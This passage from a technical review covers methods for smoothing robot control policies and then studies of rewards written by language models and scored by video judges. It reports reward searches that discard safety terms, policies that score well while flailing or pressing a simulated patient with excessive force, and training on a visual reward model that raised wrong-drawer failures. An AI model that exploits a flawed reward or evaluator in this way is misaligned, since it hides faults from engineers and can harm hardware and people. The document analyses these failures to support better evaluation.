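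*Beyond Action Residuals* (Yu, Lei et al., 2026) compared CAPS with a filter on a simulated robot arm, whose policy added learned corrections to the actions of a fixed policy. Without either method, the arm succeeded on 90.7% of 150 starting layouts, with a mean jerk of 32.3 metres per second cubed. The filter, which averaged the last four commands, lowered jerk to 27.5 and left success at about 90%, but it delayed commands by about 60 milliseconds on average. Weak CAPS raised success to 96.0% and lowered jerk to 29.7, while strong CAPS lowered jerk to 19.2 but reduced success to 73.3%.

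The team's own method used no smoothing. It applied the learned corrections to an internal representation in the fixed policy instead of to the policy's actions, and reached 98.7% success with a jerk of 19.7. Correcting the actions directly may therefore cause some of the jitter, and moving the corrections can work better than adding a smoothness term.

### L2C2 and its revision

CAPS disturbs every state by the same amount, so it encourages smoothness even where the robot needs to react sharply. L2C2, which Taisuke Kobayashi introduced in 2022, bases each disturbance on how much the state changed in one step:

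$$\tilde{s} = s + \sigma\,(s' - s)\,\epsilon, \qquad -1 \le \epsilon_i \le 1$$

The next state is s′, and each input i gets its own random number ε_i. With σ = 1, a joint angle that changed by 0.02 radians gets a disturbance of at most 0.02 radians, and an input that did not change gets none. L2C2 then penalises the difference between the policy's behaviour at s and at the disturbed state. It also smooths the value function, the learned estimate of future reward.

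The original method often had little effect. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (submitted June 2026), Kobayashi and Yamanaka trace this to three flaws in the implementation.

- The penalty gives small disturbances more weight, but it judges size by the largest random number among all the inputs. With 45 inputs that number averages 0.98, so nearly every disturbance counts as large and gets close to the minimum weight, a hundredth of the maximum.
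- The measure of difference between two policies levels off at 1. Where the policy is most sensitive, the penalty hardly changes and gives training no direction in which to improve.
- The loss averages over all sampled states, so a few very sensitive states have little influence.

The revision rescales the weights, replaces the capped measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, and gives more influence to the worst states. Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested it on three simulated tasks with two learning algorithms and 20 random seeds. The original had almost no smoothing effect. The revision gave smoother actions in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and better performance in five. None of the changes made much difference on its own.

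They then trained walking policies for a physical Unitree Go2, keeping the smoothness penalties already in the reward. Each policy carried out the same series of forward, sideways and turning commands ten times. With the revised loss, the joints moved more smoothly and did less mechanical work, and the tracking error did not differ significantly. The body's vertical acceleration also fell, which they interpret as softer landings. The reward penalties alone had therefore left room for smoother motion.

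The Go2 trials also included a simpler form of L2C2, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka say Zhao and colleagues used on the dancing humanoid. It made the Go2 move slightly more smoothly partway through training but perform worse on every measure by the end. Success on one robot is therefore weak evidence that the simpler form will help another.

### Limiting sensitivity with a gradient penalty

A policy is Lipschitz-constrained, as *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) explains, if its output can change by at most a fixed multiple K of any change in its input:

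$$\lVert \pi(o_1) - \pi(o_2) \rVert \le K\,\lVert o_1 - o_2 \rVert$$

In practice, training usually encourages this property without guaranteeing it. The method known as LCP adds a gradient penalty to the loss, as in the humanoid walking controller *DAMP* (2026):

$$L_{\text{GP}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \nabla_{s} \log \pi(a \mid s) \rVert^2\,\big]$$

The penalty is large if a small change in the state would greatly change how likely the policy is to choose the sampled action a.

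The action Jacobian penalty is more direct than LCP. It is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, a table of how much each command changes per unit change in each input. LCP tests only one direction of the Jacobian with each sampled action, so it needs many samples to cover all directions.

In the humanoid imitation tests, LCP left 9.5% of the action's energy above 10 Hz in walking, 21.0% in footwork and 33.5% in the backflip, about as much as no smoothing. The Jacobian penalty on an ordinary network left 2.1%, 5.6% and 4.0%. But the test may have put LCP at a disadvantage. Both penalties had a weight of 10, and this version of LCP penalises the squared size of Jᵀ(a − μ), where μ is the policy's mean action. With exploration noise of variance 0.01, that averages to a hundredth of the Jacobian penalty, so LCP was too weak if the code follows the published formula.

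Other teams also found LCP disappointing. Kobayashi and Yamanaka still saw jitter when they used it on a simulated double pendulum with noisy readings. They explain that a gradient describes only an infinitely small neighbourhood, so a policy can be flat at one state and steep a short distance away. In all these tests, though, LCP was a baseline for a team with a competing method, so the results depend on how carefully that team tuned LCP.

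The Jacobian penalty is expensive with an ordinary network. Each training iteration took about 1.5 times as long and training needed almost twice as many iterations, so the total time roughly tripled. To avoid this, the team designed a network that receives only the reference motion and produces a matrix K_t and an offset k_t for each moment. The action is then

$$a_t = K_t\, s_t + k_t + \hat{a}_t$$

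where â_t is the joint angle in the reference motion. The Jacobian is now just K_t, so the penalty costs almost nothing. This network learned fastest on all three motions and cut the high-frequency share to 0.9% in walking and 1.3% in footwork, but only to 8.7% in the backflip. The penalty limits how strongly actions depend on the state, but not how fast K_t and k_t change with time, and a backflip needs fast changes.

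The team also ran these policies on a physical Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm, and the robot hopped while swinging the arm. They tested no comparison policy on hardware, so the trial shows that the method works on a real robot but not how much shaking it prevents.

### Smoothing over states that really occur

CAPS and L2C2 both invent the neighbouring states that they test, and some of those may never occur. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use only recorded states. Their method, ASAP, treats two states as similar if both could follow from the same previous state. The network gets a second output, π_P, which learns to predict the next action from the previous state. The loss then penalises the distance between the actual action and the prediction:

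$$L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1}) \rVert^2$$

The next state can't be predicted exactly, so the predictor learns roughly the average action across the possible next states. Moving the policy's actions towards that average makes them respond less to random variation.

ASAP also uses a term from an earlier method, Grad-CAPS, that penalises the second difference of the actions, a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}. The commands 0, 0.1, 0.2 have a second difference of zero, while 0, 0.1, 0 have one of −0.2. The policy can therefore make large movements with little penalty as long as their speed changes gradually.

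Kwak and Hwang tested ASAP only in simulation. On six standard tasks, it lowered the roughness score by an average of 43.3% with one learning algorithm and 27.9% with another, mostly without reducing performance. On an arm lifting a cube, roughness fell by 60% and the average return barely changed, but the spread between training runs doubled. Kwak and Hwang think smoothing restricted exploration and stopped some runs from learning the task.

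*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the same university, argues that the temporal term of CAPS is enough by itself. If two states can both lead to the same next state, the term pulls their actions towards the action for that next state, and so towards each other. The paper proves that the average squared difference between two such actions is at most twice the temporal penalty. Its method, CATS, raises the weight on this term steadily from zero during training, so the policy can learn the task before it has to be smooth.

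In simulation, CATS was the smoothest of seven policies in nine of ten combinations of task and algorithm. On a four-legged "ant", for example, it cut the roughness score from 2.286 to 0.557 and raised the return from 3,656 to 4,251, while ASAP had a roughness score of 1.383 and a return of 3,588. Ahn and colleagues also report less oscillation on a physical robot. In the drone tests, however, policies with only the temporal term were about seven times as rough in flight as those with both terms. The drone policies did not have the gradual increase in weight. The proof covers only states that share a next state, but a sensor error can produce a reading that no real state would give.

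### Network designs and the 2024 benchmark

A network's architecture can also limit its sensitivity. Spectral normalisation rescales a layer's weights to cap how much the layer can amplify a change in its input. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* used it on a humanoid in place of LCP's gradient penalty. LipsNet divides the network's output by the size of its gradient and multiplies the result by a learned factor that varies with the state. The policy can then stay sensitive where the task requires it, but the robot has to compute a gradient at every control step.

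Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods with an unsmoothed policy on eight simulated tasks, using nine training runs for each. The best method was a hybrid of LipsNet and L2C2, which they report improved smoothness by 26.8% on average and reduced performance by at most 2.8%. Those figures exclude two tasks with highly variable results. On one of them, landing a spacecraft, the hybrid's average return fell from 170 to −281. Based on the published averages, the hybrid also lost about 3.6% on a reaching task that the reported figures seem to include.

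The benchmark also shows that a low roughness score can be misleading. Spectral normalisation on the output layer reduced the roughness score for a robot hand turning a cube from 1.82 to 0.09, by far the lowest of any method. But the return also fell, from 5,025 to 166, so the hand had hardly learned the task.

Christmann and colleagues then ran every method on a physical quadruped and recorded six-second stretches of three tasks. Domain randomisation alone made the robot's actions smoother, and the differences between methods shrank. On two of the tasks, several methods produced rougher actions than the ordinary policy with randomisation. L2C2 and the hybrid did best. However, Kobayashi and Yamanaka later found that the original L2C2 barely smoothed anything. They attribute the earlier success to L2C2's smoothing of the value function.

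### Limits on motion during training

A penalty permits any amount of roughness if the policy gains enough extra reward from it, whereas a constraint sets a limit in physical units. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) removed all smoothness penalties from the reward of a Unitree G1 humanoid and instead limited action rate, joint acceleration, torque and velocity. Their method, DeCap, sets much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs, which have to absorb shocks from the ground. The joint acceleration limit is 20 radians per second squared for the arms and 600 for the legs.

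DeCap enforces the limits by discounting future reward. At each step it calculates a termination probability δ, which depends on how close the robot is to its limits, and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − δ. δ is zero below 70% of a limit, then rises smoothly and can reach 1 beyond the limit. An arm joint at 85% of a limit gives δ = 0.375, so the robot loses more than a third of all future reward. These constraints shape what the policy learns, but nothing in the method stops the policy from exceeding the limits after training.

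In simulation on flat ground, the arms' action rate was 0.65 with DeCap, 1.72 with smoothness rewards, 1.76 with LCP, and 1.63 with an older constraint method that reacts only after a violation. On the physical humanoid, Panchal and colleagues report that the upper body's action rate was 2.5 times lower and its acceleration 2.18 times lower with DeCap than with smoothness rewards. The same limits worked on grass, gravel and slopes. Someone still has to choose those limits, and Panchal and colleagues based them on the measured motion of an ordinary policy.

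### Moving smoothness from the reward to the loss

*Athena-WBC* tested whether it matters where the smoothness term goes. The policies learned to make a simulated 80 kg humanoid follow recorded human motions, all with the same tracking reward and the same penalties for breaking physical limits. The table shows results on 227 demanding recordings held out from training, except for the last column, which covers a larger set of clips.

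| Smoothing | Success | Action rate | High-frequency share of action energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 91.8% | 0.54 | 0.009 |
| None | 95.3% | 1.46 | 0.063 |
| CAPS temporal term in the loss | 93.3% | 0.85 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAPS term in the loss | 93.4% | 0.56 | 0.007 |

Without smoothing, the high-frequency share rose on 4,309 of 4,319 clips. Moving the smoothing into the loss removed nearly all of this jitter and kept a little under half of the success gained by dropping the reward penalties. Grad-CAPS came closest to the original policy's smoothness while still tracking better.

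The team also removed the penalties on torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration from the unsmoothed policy, and did not restore them for the Grad-CAPS policy. Part of the Grad-CAPS policy's advantage may therefore come from freedom to use more effort rather than from where the smoothing is applied. The final controller was also less smooth. After the team combined several policies into one and trained it further, its action rate was 1.03, nearly twice that of the original. The paper has no systematic tests on a physical robot.

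### Cost, tuning and evidence

| Method | Extra cost | What engineers have to tune | Loss of performance in tests | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-change reward | Very little | A weight for each task | Backflip failed at the highest weight | Weight comparison only simulated |
| Output filter | Delay on the robot | Filter strength | Overshoot, or loss of control with one filter | Filter comparisons only simulated |
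| CAPS | Some training time | Two weights and the noise level | 79% higher tracking error than Neuroflight | Drone |
| Revised L2C2 | Some training time | Mainly the range of the weights | Slower simulated ant at high strength | Go2, ten trials |
| LCP | Second derivatives in training | One weight | Slow learning of footwork | Results above are simulated |
| Action Jacobian penalty | About triple training time, or little with the special network | One weight, the same for every motion tested | Special network less smooth in the backflip | Spot, without a baseline |
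| ASAP | An extra output in training | Three weights | Some cube-lifting runs failed | None |
| CATS | Very little | One weight | Little or none | One robot |
| LipsNet with L2C2 | A gradient at every control step | Settings for both methods | Spacecraft landing failed | Quadruped, six-second recordings |
| DeCap | Little reported | Eight limits | Arms move less by design | G1 on several terrains |
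| Grad-CAPS in *Athena-WBC* | Some training time | One weight | Success two points below no smoothing | None |

The teams used different robots, tasks and tuning budgets, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. A team with a working reward can try a loss term without adding computation or delay on the robot, because the network architecture stays the same. Filters and LipsNet do add computation or delay there.

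### What a smoothness score leaves out

Smoothness scores measure shaking only indirectly. The score from Mysore and colleagues multiplies strength by frequency, so it gives the same value to a large swing at 2 Hz, which may be an ordinary stride, and a swing a tenth the size at 20 Hz, which may be a buzz.

Scores based on commands also miss what happens between commands. At 50 commands a second, these scores cannot represent anything above 25 Hz. Suppose a joint's target angle rises steadily at 1 radian per second. The commands form a perfect ramp, but the target jumps by 0.02 radians every 20 milliseconds. At a stiffness of 25, each jump changes the torque by 0.5 newton-metres, unless the motor's firmware interpolates between commands. If the joint carries little load, the torque may reverse between jumps, and gears with play in them can then knock even though the commands are smooth.

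None of these comparisons measured sound. The evidence that smoother policies make motors quieter comes mainly from the dance experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who heard a buzz only without L2C2. Some teams measured quantities more closely related to wear and heat, such as the drone's current and the work done by the Go2's joints.

The scores can also miss slow shaking. Some of the *Athena-WBC* policies swayed gently, and giving CAPS or Grad-CAPS more weight did not stop the swaying. A slow sway changes the action very little from one step to the next, so these terms barely penalise it.

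### Smoothness and recovery from a push

Making a policy less sensitive to noise can also weaken its response to a real disturbance. Suppose a policy's output can change by at most twice the change in its input. A sensor error of 0.01 radians moves the joint targets by at most 0.02 radians, and a push that tilts the body by 0.1 radians moves them by at most 0.2. Halving the limit halves both the largest jitter and the largest correction. A policy that receives only the latest reading cannot distinguish a small error from a small tilt. A filter can separate slow changes from fast ones, but it delays every correction.

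Some methods might weaken a robot's ability to recover its balance. ASAP pulls the action towards the average response to whatever might happen next, so it could discourage a distinctive response to a shove. The revised L2C2 applies the strongest smoothing in the most sensitive states, which may include moments when the robot is catching itself. DeCap limits arm joints to 1.5 radians per second during training, but a quick arm swing can help a falling robot regain its balance.

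No published result compares how well smoothed and unsmoothed policies recover from a measured push. The Jacobian-penalty paper states that filters significantly reduce the response to disturbances but does not test this. The closest hardware evidence suggests that smoothing can help. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka removed the pauses between commands and doubled the sideways speed, the Go2 fell with the ordinary policy and stayed up with the revised L2C2. But that test changed the commands, which the policy receives directly as inputs. The policy has to detect a push from changes in its sensor readings, and smoothing trains it to respond less to those changes.

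## Tests of rewards written or judged by language and vision models

People wrote the rewards in the comparisons above. A language model can also write a reward, as a short program, and revise it after each round of training. This replaces much of the engineers' trial and error, but something still has to decide which of the trained policies behaved best. If that decision ignores shaking and noise, nothing in the search favors policies with less of them.

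### The automated loop

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, describe five stages that most of these methods share:

1. A language model receives a task description, often with the simulator's source code, and writes candidate reward functions.
2. Software checks that the candidates run.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
4. An evaluator scores the policies.
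5. The search keeps the best reward or rewards, and the language model revises them using the results.

The rewards a language model writes for the same task can differ greatly. In one round on a simulated button-pressing task, a model wrote eight working rewards. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

Most later methods follow Eureka, which trains on 16 candidate rewards per round. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that AI agents write for robots, reports that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. Between rounds, the language model that writes the rewards receives a record of how each reward term changed during training. Removing that record lowered the average score by 28.6% on one group of tasks.

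Some methods score policies with the benchmark's measure of success. Others use a video judge, a model that takes images of the robot and a description of the task and rates how well the robot did it.

### How selection can remove smoothness terms

The search looks for the reward R whose trained policy scores highest:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\,\big]$$

Here 𝒜_M(R) is the policy trained on R in the simulator M, and F is the evaluator's score. A smoothness term in R affects which reward is chosen only by changing the policy's score under F. If F measures speed and the smoothness term slows the robot slightly, the search will rank the reward higher without it.

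Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) write in *DrEureka* that Eureka's search tends to favour rewards without safety terms such as a torque penalty, because a simulated robot can often score higher by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally.

In one example from their own data, the task was to make a four-legged Unitree Go1 run at 2 metres per second, and the score at each step was exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25) for forward speed v. GPT-4 wrote one reward from the task description alone and another from a description that included safety requirements. In simulation, the resulting policies ran at 1.83 and 1.70 metres per second. At those average speeds they would score about 0.89 and 0.70 per step, so a search choosing between the two would pick the reward written without safety requirements. The physical robot fell on its face at the starting line under that reward's policy, but walked at 1.21 metres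 per second under the other.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omitted attributes therefore applies to choosing a reward as well as to choosing a policy. Even if a language model proposes a reward with every term an engineer would want, the search can still discard it.

Adding penalties after the search is also risky. Ma and colleagues warn that a safety term that is scaled too large can make the robot overly cautious. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, where badly scaled extra terms in training code written by coding agents outweighed the task reward.

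### DrEureka on a physical quadruped

DrEureka extends Eureka by adding a safety instruction to the prompt and having the language model choose the ranges for domain randomisation. Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a five-metre indoor track.

| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, without safety instruction | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
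| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Generated, average of 16 settings | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |

In the main comparison, the speeds were 0.0 metres per second for plain Eureka, 1.66 for the full method and 1.32 for the human design. The reward and the randomisation change together, so this comparison cannot show how much the reward contributed. With the same human-designed randomisation, the generated reward gave 1.35 and the human reward 1.32, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the full method's lead over the human design therefore seems to come from the randomisation.

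The paper's appendix reports a separate test of the safety instruction, comparing the two generated rewards without randomisation. The only intended difference was the prompt, and real speed rose from 0.0 to 1.21 metres per second with the instruction.

The instruction was quite specific. It told the language model that the policy would run on a real robot and should be "as steady and stable as possible with minimal action rate". It also asked for a torso height of 0.34 metres, a level body, smooth leg motion and joints within their limits. The final reward multiplied five factors:

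$$r = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5g}\; \ell\; e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here h is torso height, g is the error in body orientation, ℓ is 1 if all joints are within their limits and 0 otherwise, and the last factor falls as the action changes faster. Every factor except speed, which was already in the task, corresponds to a request in the instruction. The language model chose the formulas and scales, but people had identified what was missing.

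Plain Eureka's reward already had a smoothness term, which weakens the experiment as evidence about shaking. The term subtracted 0.25 times the change in action from a speed reward of at most 1. If all twelve outputs jump by 1, the change has a length of about 3.46. DrEureka's smoothness factor then removes 29% of the reward, while plain Eureka's term subtracts 0.87 if it measures the change the same way. Plain Eureka may therefore have penalised jitter more heavily than DrEureka did.

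The policy trained with the plain reward failed because of its gait. In simulation, the robot ran with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground. The plain reward had no term for height or tilt, so it did not discourage this. DrEureka's reward cuts the score by 39% when the torso is 10 centimetres too low.

### An instruction does not change the selection score

The safety instruction affects which rewards the language model proposes, but DrEureka selects among them by simulated task score, so it can choose a reward that leaves out part of the instruction.

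This may have happened when Ma and colleagues used the method to make a robot hand rotate a cube. The prompt specified a "smooth and steady" policy, yet the final reward had no term for changes in action, torque or effort. It rewarded rotation and penalised sideways motion of the cube, dropping it, and moving the fingers far from their starting pose. The human-written reward for the same task penalised torque and mechanical work. The best generated policy rotated the cube almost three times as far as the one trained on the human-written reward, but the paper reports neither motor current nor noise.

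For a third task, balancing the Go1 on a yoga ball, the prompt included an explicit request for penalties on jittery or fast actions that might burn out the motors. In a logged search, the language model first set the weight of the penalty on action changes to 0.1, then raised it to 0.5. Dividing the logged penalty by its weight and by the episode length gives a rough measure of jitter, the average change per output. Late in training, this was about 3.0 with the first reward and 1.8 with the second. The language model had also changed the height term, so the higher penalty weight may not explain the whole drop.

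### Jerky policies from an unchanged reward

Ma and colleagues also made robots move jerkily without changing the reward. DrEureka normally takes a policy trained without randomisation, varies one physical parameter at a time and records the values at which the policy still succeeds. The language model then chooses randomisation ranges within those bounds.

In one test the language model received no bounds, and in another it received very wide ones, such as a shift of up to 10 metres in the robot's centre of mass. In each test, 15 of the 16 resulting policies were jerky and dangerous on the physical robot, often immediately tripping the motors' power protection. The team counted those 15 as not moving, which brought the average speed to 0.09 metres per second without bounds and 0.08 with wide bounds.

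All these policies were trained with the five-factor DrEureka reward, which includes a smoothness factor, so the jerking came from the range of simulated physics and its effect on training, not from a missing reward term. The problem was milder when the team randomised over the full range within the normal bounds. The robot walked at 1.43 metres per second, but with higher hip torques than policies trained on the narrower generated ranges.

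Each of these policies had trained on a different range of physics, so the team could not screen them by their simulated scores and had to run them all on the robot.

### Comparing the methods under equal budgets

DrEureka (2024) used GPT-4. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recently tested newer methods with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Their benchmark, BIRD, implements 14 published methods in one framework, and they compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Five of the six trained 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, trains one candidate per round and used about a tenth as much simulated experience as the others.

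REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The Reward Design Agent, the only one of the six methods to use a video judge instead of the benchmark's score, did better on the fourth, HumanoidBench. Most of the other differences between methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

The team also tested 30 individual design choices, and four clearly helped:

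- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward
- summarising the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- giving the language model the last four turns of history

These choices raised the benchmark score, so the test does not show whether they made the robots move more smoothly.

Extra rounds brought diminishing returns. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, a term missing from the first round may stay missing unless the feedback points to the fault.

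The rewards also did not become more like the benchmarks' own, even though the search found ones that trained successful policies. The team measured the distance between each round's best reward and the one supplied with the task, across four methods and ten robot-arm tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten.

### High scores with unnatural motion

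To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the study's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and the scores put the clips in the same order.

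| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: arm moves objects | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo: simple simulated bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: arm helps a patient | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The score agreed well with people's judgments where the result was easy to see, such as an open drawer. Agreement was weak on Assistax, where success depends on contact force, and on HumanoidBench, where it depends on forward speed. On Assistax, people gave credit that the score did not when the arm reached the patient, although they often could not see whether the tool was touching the target. On HumanoidBench, the score rewarded upright forward motion that people did not accept as walking or crawling.

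Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies exceeded 75% of the reference reward, the formula supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the paper describes the robots as flailing. Two hand-scripted policies earned similar rewards by hopping backwards and by rocking in place, so the problem was in the formula itself and not only in the behavior the learning algorithms found.

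The HumanoidBench formula includes factors for low control effort, posture and speed. A policy could still flail and score well, much as a jittery policy can outscore a smooth one when the smoothness penalty is too weak.

In the most alarming result, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward for these tasks includes contact-force terms, but a brief peak may lower the total over 1,000 steps only slightly. Part of the peak may also be a contact artefact of the physics engine, like those that the *Olaf* reward had to cap.

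These ratings support the claim that a high score can accompany bad motion, but they do not show how often it happens. Both raters were authors who knew the study's purpose. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.54 for naturalness and 0.83 for completion. Only two tasks came from HumanoidBench, and the team used only one language model. A low naturalness rating can reflect jerky motion or a strange posture, so the study does not show how often the simulated robots shook. None of the policies ran on a physical robot.

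### How accurate video judges are

The video judge in BIRD was also Claude Opus 5, which received 20 evenly spaced frames from each run. On low-scoring policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's were. On high-scoring policies, its average error almost doubled to about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. The judge was therefore least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, which matters more as the search progresses.

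Twenty frames are also too few to show shaking. In a run of 1,000 steps, they are 50 steps apart, or one second for a policy that acts 50 times a second. The command jitter that *Athena-WBC* measured, at 8 to 25 Hz, goes through at least eight cycles between frames. A judge would need more than 16 frames a second to capture even the 8 Hz jitter, and the joint would have to move far enough to show in the image.

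Video judges also misjudge outcomes that leave visible traces. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 (guessing would give 0.5) on FailBench, a set of robot manipulation attempts. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. In studies that report the direction of the errors, judges tend to accept failures as successes. One judge passed 61 of 101 failed runs.

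Improving a policy can make the remaining failures harder to detect. In another study that Li and colleagues describe, researchers tuned a controller using successes confirmed by the simulator, not the judge, and its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some of the remaining failures, the object hovered instead of resting in place. The judge accepted 50.0% of these hovering failures, up from 31.1% before the tuning, because the object was now more often below the rim of a tray, where the judge rarely detected the error.

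### Training against a visual reward

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on a reward supplied by a video judge. The judge was Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a run. The robot had to open the middle drawer, and opening the upper one counted as a wrong-object failure.

Training on Robometer, a visual reward model, raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on a second visual reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised both. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged.

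The problem also appeared on a physical arm, where the team ran 120 trials for each kind of policy. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. After training in simulation, the rate was 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the completion record.

An engineer who checked only whether success had improved would have approved the Robometer policies. The reward model also looked accurate. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. For wrong-object failures, it did so only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most failures in the test set were attempts that achieved very little. Robometer did well on those, which hid its weakness on wrong-object failures.

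Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training that penalises departures from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then makes each possible run τ more or less likely according to its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A smaller β allows a larger departure. When the change is small, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. For the drawer policy, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while all runs averaged 0.32. Both types should therefore become more common, and runs that achieved little should become less common.

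For example, if every run scored exactly the average for its type, setting 1/β to 1 would raise successes from 17% to 23% of runs and wrong-object failures from 14% to 18%.

The team turned this rule into a test that engineers can apply before training. The engineers run the initial policy, label the outcomes and compare average rewards. The test was right in all nine studies where the team used it, and seven of those predictions were made before training. In one cube-stacking setup that the test flagged, the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

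Luo and colleagues did not study shaking, but their rule suggests that if a judge gives shaky and smooth successes the same score, training would make both more common by the same factor. Shaky runs would then increase without being favoured. If shaking improves the visible result, for instance by holding an object closer to its target, training would favour it. Engineers could check for this by using joint data to separate shaky runs from smooth ones, then comparing the judge's average scores for each group.

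After each run, the team's repair returns every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, re-renders the frames and has Robometer score the new images. This removed the increase in wrong-object failures because the error showed up as a moved object. The repair would not help with shaking, since a shaking arm may leave every object where it should be.

### Sound, current and force

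A video judge has no direct evidence of faults that people usually notice by hearing or touching the robot. The table lists what a judge would need to detect each one.

| Fault | What spaced video frames show | What would reveal it | Available in an ordinary simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command jitter | Nothing | The policy's outputs at every step | Yes |
| Shaking of the body | Perhaps an odd pose | Joint velocities at every step | Yes, if the simulated robot also shakes |
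| Buzzing motors | Nothing | A microphone | No, only stand-ins such as joint jerk |
| Hard footfalls | Little | Foot speed at contact, or a microphone | Foot speed only |
| Excessive contact force | Contact, but not its strength | A force sensor | Yes, with errors in the contact model |
| Overheating | Nothing until the robot stops | Motor temperature or current | Only with an added heat model |

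More training on robot video may not fill these gaps. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) tested how well simple readouts could recover contact force from the internal representations of video models. The readouts detected contact, but their force estimates covered too narrow a range. Three of four models with extra robot training tracked force no better than the versions without it, and the fourth improved on only one of the two datasets. A judge that works from the same images has the same evidence, although these models were not themselves judges.

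The descriptions attached to robot data do not help much either. *TaF-VLA* (2026) points out that standard datasets label a run with an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and leave out how hard the robot should grip or press.

Several projects give robots these missing signals to help them act, not to judge their behavior. *Audio-VLA* (2025) adds contact sound to a policy that otherwise works from images and instructions. *VisForce* (2026) draws the actuator forces onto camera images at the fingertips. In FORCA, a robot-arm study described by Li and colleagues, programs with force data turned a door handle in ten out of ten trials, while programs without it succeeded once. Force data can therefore be very useful to a controller, but this does not show that a judge would use it well.

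Some evaluators already use more than images. RoboCritics, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, checks recorded robot motion for excessive joint speeds, collisions and unsafe poses. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also built a search method whose video judge receives simulator states along with the frames. The method outperformed the Reward Design Agent, on which it was based, but it included four other changes, so the benefit of the simulator states is unclear. They recommend giving a judge any quantity the task depends on, such as velocity for a task about speed.

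The same approach could cover command jitter, joint jerk and torque, which a simulator already computes. Motor noise is harder to cover, because even audio generated from simulated video, as in *The Sound of Simulation*, cannot reliably reproduce a buzz that is not visible in the images. Judging motor noise would require recordings from the physical robot.

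## Studies of how designers write and revise rewards

Most practitioners write a reward, train an agent on it, look at the result and change the reward. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward they had designed, which for half of them was for a robotics task. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and 18 had judged it by watching the trained agent, which in simulation can reveal a strange gait but not a motor that would buzz on hardware.

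### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied how trial and error affects a reward, using a small simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The task score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

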